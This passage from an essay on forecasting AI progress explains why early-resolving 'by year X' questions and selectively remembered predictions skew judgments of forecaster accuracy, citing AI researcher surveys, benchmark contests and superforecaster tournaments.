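Early results are misleading because a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve "yes" in any year, but can't resolve "no" until 2040. Suppose someone makes 100 forecasts, each correctly giving an event a 5% chance of happening in the first year and a 50% chance of happening within 15 years. After a year, about five of the events will have happened, all long before the forecaster's median date, and the other 95 questions will still be open. Someone who looked only at the resolved questions would wrongly conclude that the forecaster expected events far too late.

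For example, the Millennium Prize forecast became a striking case of underestimation as soon as the proof appeared, while slower-moving questions from the same panel remain open.

The same problem affects the surveys of AI researchers. Asterisk found that six milestones had come earlier than the 2016 group expected and six later, while nine had come earlier than the 2022 group expected and none later. This difference does not by itself show that accuracy fell, because the earliest date the 2022 group gave was 2024 and the article counted milestones only up to 2023, so none could yet have been late.

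There is still good evidence that the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected progress to be slower than it was. AI had already reached some of the milestones on their list. For example, they expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series by 2027, but it could already do so in 2019. ChatGPT reached five more milestones within three months of the survey, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

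Questions about a score on a fixed date avoid this bias because they resolve on time whether AI progress is fast or slow. Steinhardt's contest and the 2025 survey are therefore more reliable guides than lists of milestones, but together they cover only nine benchmarks. The 2022 tournament also used two of Steinhardt's benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, so it adds less new evidence than it would have with entirely different ones.

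People also remember forecasts selectively, which biases their view of how accurate forecasts have been. Musk's missed deadline is easy to quote and mock. Hardly anyone quotes the superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold, which was in some ways a worse forecast because they had months to think about it and a reputation for accuracy. People who doubt that general AI is near tend to collect forecasts that were too optimistic about progress, while people who expect it soon collect those that were too cautious. Avoiding this bias requires counting every forecast in a set fixed in advance.

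None of the sets graded so far tests a forecast of general AI. Nearly all the resolved AI questions covered periods of a few months to three years and were about tests that already existed. The tournament's next large group of questions, including the one about Bostrom, resolves in 2030, eight years after people answered them.
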